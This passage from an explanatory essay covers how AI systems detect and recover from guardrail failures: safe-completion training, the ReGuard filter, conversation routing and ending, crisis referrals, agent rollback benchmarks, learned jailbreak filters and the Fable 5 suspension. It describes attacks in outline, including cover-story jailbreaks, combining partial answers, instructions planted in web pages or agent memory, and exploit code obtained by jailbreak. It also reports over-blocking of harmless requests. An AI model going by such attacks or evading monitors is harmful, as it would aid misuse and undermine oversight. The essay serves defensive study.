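Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company previously trained models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The older model o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously.

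Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and a safer alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. For the crime-story request, five working steps might score h = 0.9 and s = 0, so r = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a tense scene with no usable detail 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model learns to write the scene. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that it would otherwise allow.

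Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion version that differed only in its safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

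On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to be of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair showed the same shift towards milder failures. This shift matters for recovery because a milder failure leaves a monitor more time to step in before serious harm occurs.

The graders scored answers one at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model returns to a safe partial answer after an unsafe one. The reward also depends only on the prompt and the final answer. An attacker could collect several acceptable partial answers and combine them, which a conversation-level classifier would have to detect.

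In May 2026, OpenAI said its updates for sensitive conversations build on safe completion, with the model refusing the unsafe parts of a request and answering the rest cautiously. Other researchers want to keep a clear refusal and improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

### Training the alarm and the correction together

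A fallback needs time to work, and Pandya and colleagues address this with a method from control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep aircraft and robots within safe limits. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and overrides it only if it would make a later failure unavoidable. Their version, ReGuard, applies this method to an AI agent that reads a text description of its surroundings.

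The designer first defines failure by its consequences in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. A margin function ℓ(s) then measures how far a state of the world s is from failure. In driving, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and it is negative once the car has gone past that limit. Let z be what the agent knows from its history of observations and actions. The safety value of z is

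V(z) = max over policies [ min over time ℓ(s_t) ]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy, the formula finds the point where the agent comes closest to failure. It then selects the policy for which that point is farthest from failure. If V(z) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Q(z, a) is the same value if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter follows a simple rule:

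- if Q(z, a) is above zero, the agent's own action goes ahead;
- otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. If it steers left now, it will never come closer than two metres, so Q = 2. If it goes straight for one more step, it will still be three metres away, but its turning circle is too wide and even the best path will then overlap the obstacle by half a metre, so Q = −0.5. A guard that checks only the next step lets the car go straight because it will still have three metres of clearance, whereas ReGuard steers left while there is still room to turn.

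Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a world described in text, so the team trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate it through trial and error in a simulator. Each estimate moves towards

(1 − γ) × ℓ(s′) + γ × min{ ℓ(s′), highest Q at the next step }

where s′ is the next state and γ is 0.99. Training in this way carries information about a distant collision back to the earlier actions that led to it. The same estimates provide both the alarm and the correction, so the alarm takes account of what the correction can still achieve.

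In the first test, each system steered a simulated car past two obstacles, choosing left, right or straight ahead at each step. For driving, the training goals also included reaching the end of the track.

| System steering the car | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system with exact knowledge of the car's position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama model trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
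| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

A newer model with time to reason might do much better than GPT-5 did here.

In a second test, the agent had to bring a shopping cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, so a purpose-built fallback isn't always necessary.

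The third test most resembles a chat, because the system could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so the test measured whether ReGuard could put it into words the driver would follow. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it flagged as risky, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, although it flagged 62.1% of all moments.

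### A guard that only halts

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guard that can only end the run. They trained a classifier modelled on Llama Guard to predict whether the next driving action would cause a failure, and ended the run when it raised an alarm. This guard had the lowest failure rate with all three driving agents. But the agents reached the goal no more often than without a guard, because stopping a run prevents the agent from finishing it. Pandya and colleagues call ending the run cheating, because a real moving car can't be stopped that way. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents, although the team trained it only once, with the smallest agent.

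They then replaced the halting guard's stop with a correction policy. One of the policies had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout, but adding it to the guard barely improved the success rate. The classifier had learned to recognise actions that fail immediately, and by the time it flagged one, it was often too late to steer away. A developer who adds a good fallback to an existing monitor could run into the same problem.

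ReGuard identified only 56% of the actions that would lead to a failure its fallback could not prevent. It therefore sometimes lets the agent continue because it wrongly predicts that it can still correct the course later.

The method is harder to apply to conversations. It needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and there is no agreed measure of how close an answer comes to enabling a burglary. The driving test also uses fixed obstacles, while an attacker would look for situations that ReGuard misjudges. Halting is often acceptable in a chat as well, because refusing to help a burglar causes no harm comparable to a crash. The argument for a trained fallback is strongest where inaction has consequences of its own, such as when an agent is halfway through a task or a user is in distress.

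### Moving to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of the model the user had chosen. OpenAI said its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts. But reasoning takes time, and someone in distress may need a quick reply. By October, OpenAI (2025) was switching these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model.

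ChatGPT's switch to a stricter model applies to single messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users would not notice the change unless they asked, and that Turley's description covered emotional topics in general, not only acute distress. Someone writing about an ordinary break-up could therefore get the stricter model without knowing why the tone had changed. A short notice would reduce this confusion, but it might make a distressed person feel singled out.

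Routing individual messages to another model works well when the danger is confined to one reply. It works less well when a failure leaves unsafe text in the conversation, because the original model will read that text again when it resumes. A company can also route requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some requests to its Fable models. A weaker model may know less that could cause harm, but it may also be worse at handling a delicate conversation.

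### Ending the conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the strongest response a model can make within a chat, which is to end it. In Anthropic's consumer apps, Claude can do this after it has repeatedly failed to redirect an abusive or harmful user, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic introduced the feature in August 2025 as an ongoing experiment, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters, but it also expected some benefit for safeguards.

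The user can't send more messages in the ended conversation but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This keeps people from losing a long piece of work, but it also limits the value of ending a conversation as a security measure. If the padlock user edits his message at turn 5, the five steps from turn 3 are still in the context. Starting a new chat removes those steps, along with the history that a conversation-level classifier could have used against him.

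Claude can end a conversation after it has refused repeatedly, which means that its guardrails have mostly held. A model that has accepted a cover story has no reason to end the conversation. A company that wanted to end conversations after a guardrail failure would need something other than the deceived model, such as an output monitor, to trigger the ending.

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

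### When the user is in distress

A person who mentions suicidal thoughts and receives a standard refusal may conclude that nobody wants to hear about them. The model still has to withhold dangerous information while keeping the conversation going and helping the person reach other people. Halting the chat counts as a safe answer in most of the tests described so far, but it could be a failure here.

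In an example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a frightened user writes, after many messages, that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously and tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers calming exercises, suggests that he talk to a professional or someone he trusts, and asks which part frightens him most. This response would be a recovery if the model's earlier replies had gone along with the delusion.

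More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers met the company's guidelines, up from 77%. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the areas OpenAI studied, so the 91% is a better measure of how closely the model follows OpenAI's guidelines than of whether a given expert would approve. None of these figures measures what happened to users afterwards.

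Detection is also uncertain. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it accepts some false alarms to find them. A detector that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about seven false alarms for every correct one. The first response should therefore do little harm to someone who is fine, which favors a caring question over an abrupt end to the chat.

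The signs may also be spread over several conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could lead the model to treat a later, harmless conversation as dangerous.

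Independent tests are less encouraging. Common Sense Media (2025), a group that campaigns for children's online safety, worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers. It also found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*).

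The group's research institute tested ChatGPT again in 2026, before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that, after the launch, the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the chatbot's answers in a crisis had become shorter and better in substance. The institute gets some of its money from AI companies, including some whose products it evaluates.

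### Calling a person

The system can involve another person, who can visit, phone or stay with the user, as no chat model can. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the case, aiming to decide within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but includes no transcript.

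Having a person review each case before a relative is messaged limits the damage from a false alarm, since the reviewer can stop a mistaken message. But review takes time, and there could be too few reviewers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Reviewing each of these users once a week would mean about 6,000 cases an hour, which at five minutes each would require about 500 reviewers working at all times. The feature needs far fewer because it covers only people who have signed up and only the most serious cases.

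That restriction also leaves out most of the people the feature could help. NPR's reporter and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned, and a new user completed sign-up without hearing of it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that belief.

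Alerts to parents have existed for longer, but their reliability is disputed. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none produced an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI told NPR that linking takes several hours to take effect and that the testers had not waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. If alerts do depend on weeks of history, they would come too late for a teenager whose first message on the subject is already urgent. Testers could find out whether history matters by sending the same message from accounts that are equally old but have different conversation histories.

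### The padlock conversation again

The padlock user isn't in distress, and stopping him would do no harm if the system could be sure he is a burglar, but at turn 3 it can't be. The table shows a suitable response for each point at which the system might first detect the failure, and how that response would affect a novelist who had sent the same messages.

| When the system detects the failure | Response | What the burglar has | What the novelist has |
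|---|---|---|---|
| In the hidden reasoning at turn 3 | Write the scene without working detail | General facts about locks | A usable scene |
| At step three of the visible answer | Cut the answer off, remove the steps from the context, write the scene | Two general steps and perhaps part of the third | A short interruption, then a usable scene |
| At turn 4 | Remove the steps from the context and decline to simplify them | All five steps | The original steps, but no simpler version |
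| At turn 5 | Refuse, and move the rest of the conversation to a stricter model | All five steps and an easier step four | Less help with the plot |
| At turn 6 | Refuse, end the conversation and alert a reviewer | The same | A closed chat, and a stranger reading the plot |

The system can use the first two responses even on a weak suspicion, because they do little harm if the user is honest. It doesn't have to decide whether the user is lying, since an honest novelist can still use a scene that leaves out the details a burglar would need.

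By turn 5 the evidence is stronger, because the user has asked when a real neighbour will be out. The system can now justify a harsher response, but the burglar already has what he needs to open the lock. A stricter model could keep him from learning more and avoid a second mistake if he changes his story again. Ending the conversation at turn 6 adds little, because he can copy the earlier answers onto one page himself. Of the options on this list, only the reviewer could still act outside the chat.

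## What can be repaired after the harm is done?

The possible repairs depend on what the guardrail failure left behind. A chat model mostly leaves a user with information, such as instructions, and nobody can take that back once the user has read it. An agent can also change files, accounts and other people's systems, and some of those changes are easy to undo. For example, an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup.

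### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, classifies the effects of an agent's actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Suppose the padlock assistant can also manage the user's files and shop online.

| Effect | Example | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent deletes a folder that has a backup | Restore the folder | Changes made since the backup are lost |
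| Compensable | The agent orders equipment for the burglary | Cancel the order or return the goods | Fees, delay and a record of the purchase |
| Irreversible | The model gives the burglar five working steps | Nothing removes the knowledge | The burglar can open the lock |

The effects of a model's action can become harder to repair with time. Cancelling an order is easy until the parcel ships, and deleting a misdirected message works only until someone reads it, so early detection helps even after the model has acted.

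No one can take back disclosed information, but people can sometimes make it useless. The owner of a leaked password can change it, and developers can patch a software flaw. If a model has told a user how to open a neighbour's padlock, the neighbour could replace it, but someone would have to warn him, and the company that runs the model may not know who he is. Instructions for a biological weapon have no comparable remedy.

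### What people want from a repair

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In its opening example, an agent installs a routine update from a software company's official server. Attackers have taken over the server, and the update makes the computer part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines used to attack websites. The agent could disconnect the computer, which is fastest but leaves the malware in place. It could remove the update and scan for malware, or restore a full backup. It could also wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change every password, which is thorough but disruptive.

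To find out which qualities people value in a repair, the team asked 20 people with programming skills to compare written recovery plans and explain their choices. From 40 responses, the researchers derived eight criteria:

- how fully the plan deals with the harm;
- how well it sticks to the core problem;
- how likely it is to work;
- how quickly someone can carry it out;
- how well it prevents a recurrence;
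- how well it avoids new harm;
- how clearly it informs the people affected;
- how far it respects the user's choices.

A larger group of 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these criteria and picked the better plan in each pair. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough and did less for long-term prevention. Communication and user choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more in scenarios about city traffic.

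The raters judged written plans for scenarios that a language model generated, and they didn't have to live with the results. Someone whose own computer had joined a botnet might care more than they did about removing every trace of the malware.

They also often disagreed. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement on Cohen's kappa was only 0.15. This measure corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

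Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If p_e was 50%, the raters agreed on 57.5% of pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in values. Careless or uncertain ratings could produce the same figure, and the researchers could check for this by asking people to judge the same pairs again later. Either way, an agent has reason to consult the user before a drastic repair if there is time.

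The team also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. Each task begins after an agent has caused harm, such as financial loss, damaged data or a security breach. The tasks cover 25 starting situations, each used once with a limit of 15 actions and once with a limit of 50. In one situation, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public company channel. The example recovery is to delete the message, check who can open the file, post it in the right channel and explain the mistake.

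The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BackBench alone and with two ways of choosing among ten candidate plans. In one, GPT-4.1 compared the plans using the eight criteria. In the other, a reward model scored them. This was a small Qwen3 model trained on the 1,130 human choices to give preferred plans higher scores. People then compared the complete recoveries in pairs, and the team converted their choices into ratings like those in chess. A lead of d points corresponds to a predicted win rate of

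P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The reward model led the unaided agent by 120 points, which means people would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. The criteria-based method led the unaided agent by 75 points, for a preference rate of about 61%. The reward model led the criteria-based method by 45 points, for a rate of about 56%. The reported significance tests cover only the comparisons with the unaided agent.

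These ratings show which recoveries people preferred, but not how often an agent repaired the harm. One recovery could win a comparison even if both had failed. The experiment also assumes that the harm has been detected, but in the botnet example, every step looked safe to the agent at the time.

### Rolling back an agent's work

The agents in BackBench repair harm by taking further actions. A system can also save a copy of its state in advance (a checkpoint) and return to it later (a rollback). *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds both into an agent's harness, the software that runs its tools and manages its context.

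1. At regular intervals, the harness saves the agent's files, its memory and its place in the task.
2. Before each tool call, fixed rules estimate the risk. A judge model examines the unclear cases. If it is still unsure, it considers whether the call came from the user's request or from instructions planted by an attacker, for example in a web page.
3. If the judge finds an attack, the harness blocks the call and restores the latest checkpoint.
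4. The harness also lowers the agent's permissions by one level. It first removes destructive tools, and further attacks cost the agent its network access, then its ability to run programs, and finally its ability to write files.
5. After a run of safe actions, such as five in a row, the agent regains one level.

The checkpoint includes the agent's memory because an attacker may have planted a false record there, such as a note that the user approved a payment. If the rollback restored only the files, this note would remain and could mislead the agent again. The checkpoint must also predate the attack. If the harness saves a checkpoint containing the false note before anyone notices it, rolling back to that checkpoint will restore the note.

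Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks, both without an attack and under five kinds of attack. For a standard agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% to 28.7%, while task completion stayed at about 95%. When a second agent reviewed each action, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Input filtering, action checks, tool limits and rollback were used together, so the results don't show how much rollback contributed. The tools were also simulated, and restoring the harness's files would not reverse a real payment.

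Restoring the agent's own state is often not enough even when no outside system is involved. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Claude classified 35 runs as fixable by a restore to just before the first error. In 56 others, it placed the error in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. These classifications come from one model, and the researchers did not rerun the tasks. Almost none of the runs changed an outside system, so the share that a restore could fix may be lower for agents that send messages and spend money.

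### Undoing effects on other systems

Rollback can create new problems outside the agent. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Even without a rollback, an agent can repeat an action if a service carries out its request but the confirmation gets lost.

Sah and colleagues tested how two small Llama models handled lost confirmations in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. The models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. Where a model could do the task normally, it succeeded only 46.7% of the time after a lost confirmation. These figures combine three recovery methods. The simplest, retrying the request, produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials.

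A common protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With keys, success rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But only 3 of the 12 services supported the keys, and in five others with no protection, retrying always produced a duplicate. The agent's log of its actions barely helped, because it couldn't show whether the service had acted. An agent's developer therefore needs the service either to recognise repeated requests or to report what it has already done.

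Once an action has affected the outside world, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the first. Examples include refunding a charge and correcting a false announcement. Compensation can also fail, for example if a seller refuses a return.

Delaying an action's effect is often better than trying to repair it afterward. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. If the padlock agent's order were waiting in an outbox, the system could delete it, but this works only for actions that can wait.

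### Repairs that cause new failures

An attempt to correct an agent can also ruin a run that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using the open model Qwen3-14B in simulated household tasks. At one point in a task, they gave the agent either a correct description of its surroundings or one that was two actions out of date. They then continued from the same state twice, with and without an extra step that made the agent look around again, so any difference in the outcome came from that step.

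| Description the agent received | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 17 | 10 |
| Correct | 2 | 6 |

Each row had 106 tasks. When the description was out of date, looking again produced a net gain of seven tasks, or 6.6 percentage points, after subtracting the 10 tasks it spoiled. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 16.0 points, so the net gain could be due to chance.

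The team then trained a small program to decide when to intervene. It estimates p_0, the chance of success if the agent carries on, and p_1, the chance of success if it looks again, and computes

u = (1 − p_0) × p_1 − λ × p_0 × (1 − p_1)

The first part of u is large when the agent would probably fail on its own but would probably succeed if it looked again. The second part, which is weighted by λ, is large when the agent would probably succeed on its own but looking again would probably make it fail. Xiao and colleagues used λ = 2. If the chance of success is 0.5 without looking again (p_0) and 0.6 with it (p_1), then u is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the program leaves the agent alone even though looking again would improve its chances. The program also requires signs that something has gone wrong before it intervenes.

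In 300 test runs, the program raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. It never intervened in the 75 runs where the agent had correct information. A simpler detector that reacted to anything unusual raised the success rate by 2.0 points while intervening about as often. The one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

This experiment measured whether agents finished household tasks, but a rollback after a false alarm also throws away good work when it is used as a safety measure. A designer should accept more spoiled tasks, which corresponds to a lower λ, when the danger is a leak of private data than when it is a misplaced cup.

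### Learning from a known bypass

After a disclosure, a provider can still stop the same technique from working again. This is Hollnagel's potential to learn, applied to a chat service. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed a method called rapid response. The provider watches for new jailbreaks, uses a language model to write many variations of the few examples found so far, and retrains a filter on them. The filter should recognise versions of the attack the provider has never seen.

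*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) presents the Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), which automates a similar process.

1. A filter compares each request with a list of rules, which is empty at the start.
2. If the request passes, the model answers, and GPT-4o checks the request and answer together before the user sees anything.
3. If GPT-4o finds the answer harmful, the system withholds it and sends the exchange to GPT-4 Turbo.
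4. GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule. It blocks either a pattern of words or any request whose meaning is close to the original one. The filter can use it from then on.

Slater tested SISF with 520 openly harmful requests to a version of Mistral-7B that had no safety training. Over five trials, an average of 0.27% of the requests led to a harmful answer reaching the user. SISF wrote about 240 rules per trial, and these blocked 278 of the requests at the start. Slater acknowledges that the rate is low mainly because of GPT-4o's check and would stay low without the rules. The rules mainly save time, since the filter takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and GPT-4o takes about a second.

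To see how well the rules generalised, Slater let SISF learn from half of the requests, froze the rules and tried them on the other half. They blocked 178 of the 260 new requests, or 68.5%. GPT-4o caught all but one of the remaining 82. Both halves came from the same collection, so this measures how well the rules handle similar requests. Slater did not test attacks that were disguised or spread over several turns.

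In one published example, after the request "How to pick a lock", GPT-4 Turbo wrote a rule that blocks phrases such as "how to" or "guide" when they come shortly before "pick a lock". The rule would stop someone locked out of his own shed but would probably miss the padlock user at turn 3, who asks for a crime story.

On average, the learned rules blocked 4.4% of harmless requests. SISF doesn't remove old rules by itself, so for the same traffic this share can only stay level or grow until a person switches some off. Slater also warns that an attacker could deliberately get the system to create rules that are too broad. Like Self-ReSET, SISF learns nothing from a failure that its detector misses.

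### The suspension and return of Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two commercial models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It provided the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

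Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

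Anthropic complied but objected. It described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as simple, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would essentially halt the release of new leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also said that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

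Later tests supported the technical part of this objection. Anthropic found that eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. But the company had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and its statements give only its side of the dispute. There was also a case for caution, because three days after the release nobody could be sure that the reported technique was the worst one available, and withdrawing the models later would not have taken back anything they had already disclosed.

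The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on that technique. The company also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

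When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. 9to5Google notes that Fable 5 had this fallback at launch but that it became much stricter in July. A harmless user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so a user whose request is blocked might still get much the same result. The fallback mainly limits access to capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic later used Opus 5 for blocked biology requests, which it says is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

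Most of the known burden fell on harmless users. They lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and when it came back, the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. At launch, the company had already deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and many users had complained. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which reduces those customers' privacy.

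Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. A shared scale could help companies and governments withdraw models only in the gravest cases and handle narrow ones with a new classifier. None of the four measures covers whether anyone could undo the harm. A jailbreak that reveals a flaw developers can patch in a day is less dangerous than one that reveals a method with no remedy, even if the two score the same.

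## When does recovery add more safety than further prevention?

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on making guardrail failures rarer or on improving recovery from them. Which averts more harm depends largely on how much damage a failure does before the system can respond.

### A simple model

Let p be the chance that prevention fails in a dangerous conversation, and H the harm that follows if nothing interrupts the failure. Let d be the chance that the system detects a failure that has occurred, and f the share of the harm already done before the response works. A failure that the system misses does the full harm H, and one that it detects does f × H. The expected harm is

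p × [(1 − d) × H + d × f × H] = pH[1 − d(1 − f)]

Without recovery, the expected harm would be pH, so recovery removes a fraction d(1 − f) of it. The table uses p = 0.02 and d = 0.8.

| Share of harm done before the response works | Expected harm | Reduction | Prevention that would achieve the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.25 | 0.008H | 60% | Lowering p from 2% to 0.8% |
| f = 0.95 | 0.0192H | 4% | Lowering p from 2% to 1.92% |

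When f is 0.95, even a perfect detector would remove only 5% of the harm. Halving p halves the expected harm whatever f is. The formula leaves out false alarms and holds p, d and f fixed, although an attacker can influence all three.

### A short fact, a long task and a user in distress

A dangerous fact, such as the one detail missing from a weapon design, can fit in a single sentence. If the service streams its text, f is close to 1. If it holds the text back until a monitor has checked it, f is close to 0 for every failure the monitor detects, and the reduction rises from 4% to about 80%. The developer should therefore spend its recovery budget on that delay, since nothing the system does after releasing the text will help much.

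Recovery has more chances to work when a technical task is long. Suppose a harmful project takes 20 answers, each of which adds the same amount of harm, and a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. If the first alarm ends the project, the system detects 88% of such projects, on average after 36% of the harm has been done. Recovery then removes 56% of the expected harm. If the answers were useless until the project was complete, recovery would remove about 86%.

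That calculation assumes the attacker gives up after the first alarm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses a fuller model, in which safeguards work by slowing attackers down. A hypothetical developer records how long testers need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. The developer then estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time and how much time novices are willing to spend, and combines the two.

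For example, suppose a project takes 30 days with the language model's help and account bans add another 20. If half of would-be attackers would spend 30 days on it but only a fifth would spend 50, the bans reduce the number who finish by 60%. In this calculation, a detection also makes later attempts harder, an effect the simple formula leaves out. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. The paper shows how to make such an estimate but doesn't apply it to a real product.

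With a distressed user, f can take almost any value. If a model has begun to go along with someone's delusion, the harm may build up over weeks, and a better reply on the second day could prevent most of it, but a single bad reply during a crisis could do all its harm at once. Prevention has also improved a lot here, with OpenAI reporting that its October 2025 training led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. If harm fell in proportion, that would be a bigger gain than the 60% in the first row of the table, but recovery would still have to deal with the remaining 20–35% of failures.

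The response to a failure can also do harm, as when a chat ends abruptly in the middle of a crisis. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat for a user. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the process, and the user loses both the deposit and the flat. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should let the user choose which loss to accept before it stops. In the formula, the harm done by the response adds to f, and if the total exceeds 1, leaving the failure alone does less harm.

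### Detection has to work on the attacks that get through

A monitor's overall detection rate can be a poor guide to d. Suppose a service faces 1,000 attacks and prevention stops all but 20. A monitor that catches 95% of all attacks misses 50. Those 50 could include all 20 that got past prevention, which would make d zero, or none of them, which would make d 100%. Only a test on attacks that got past prevention can measure d.

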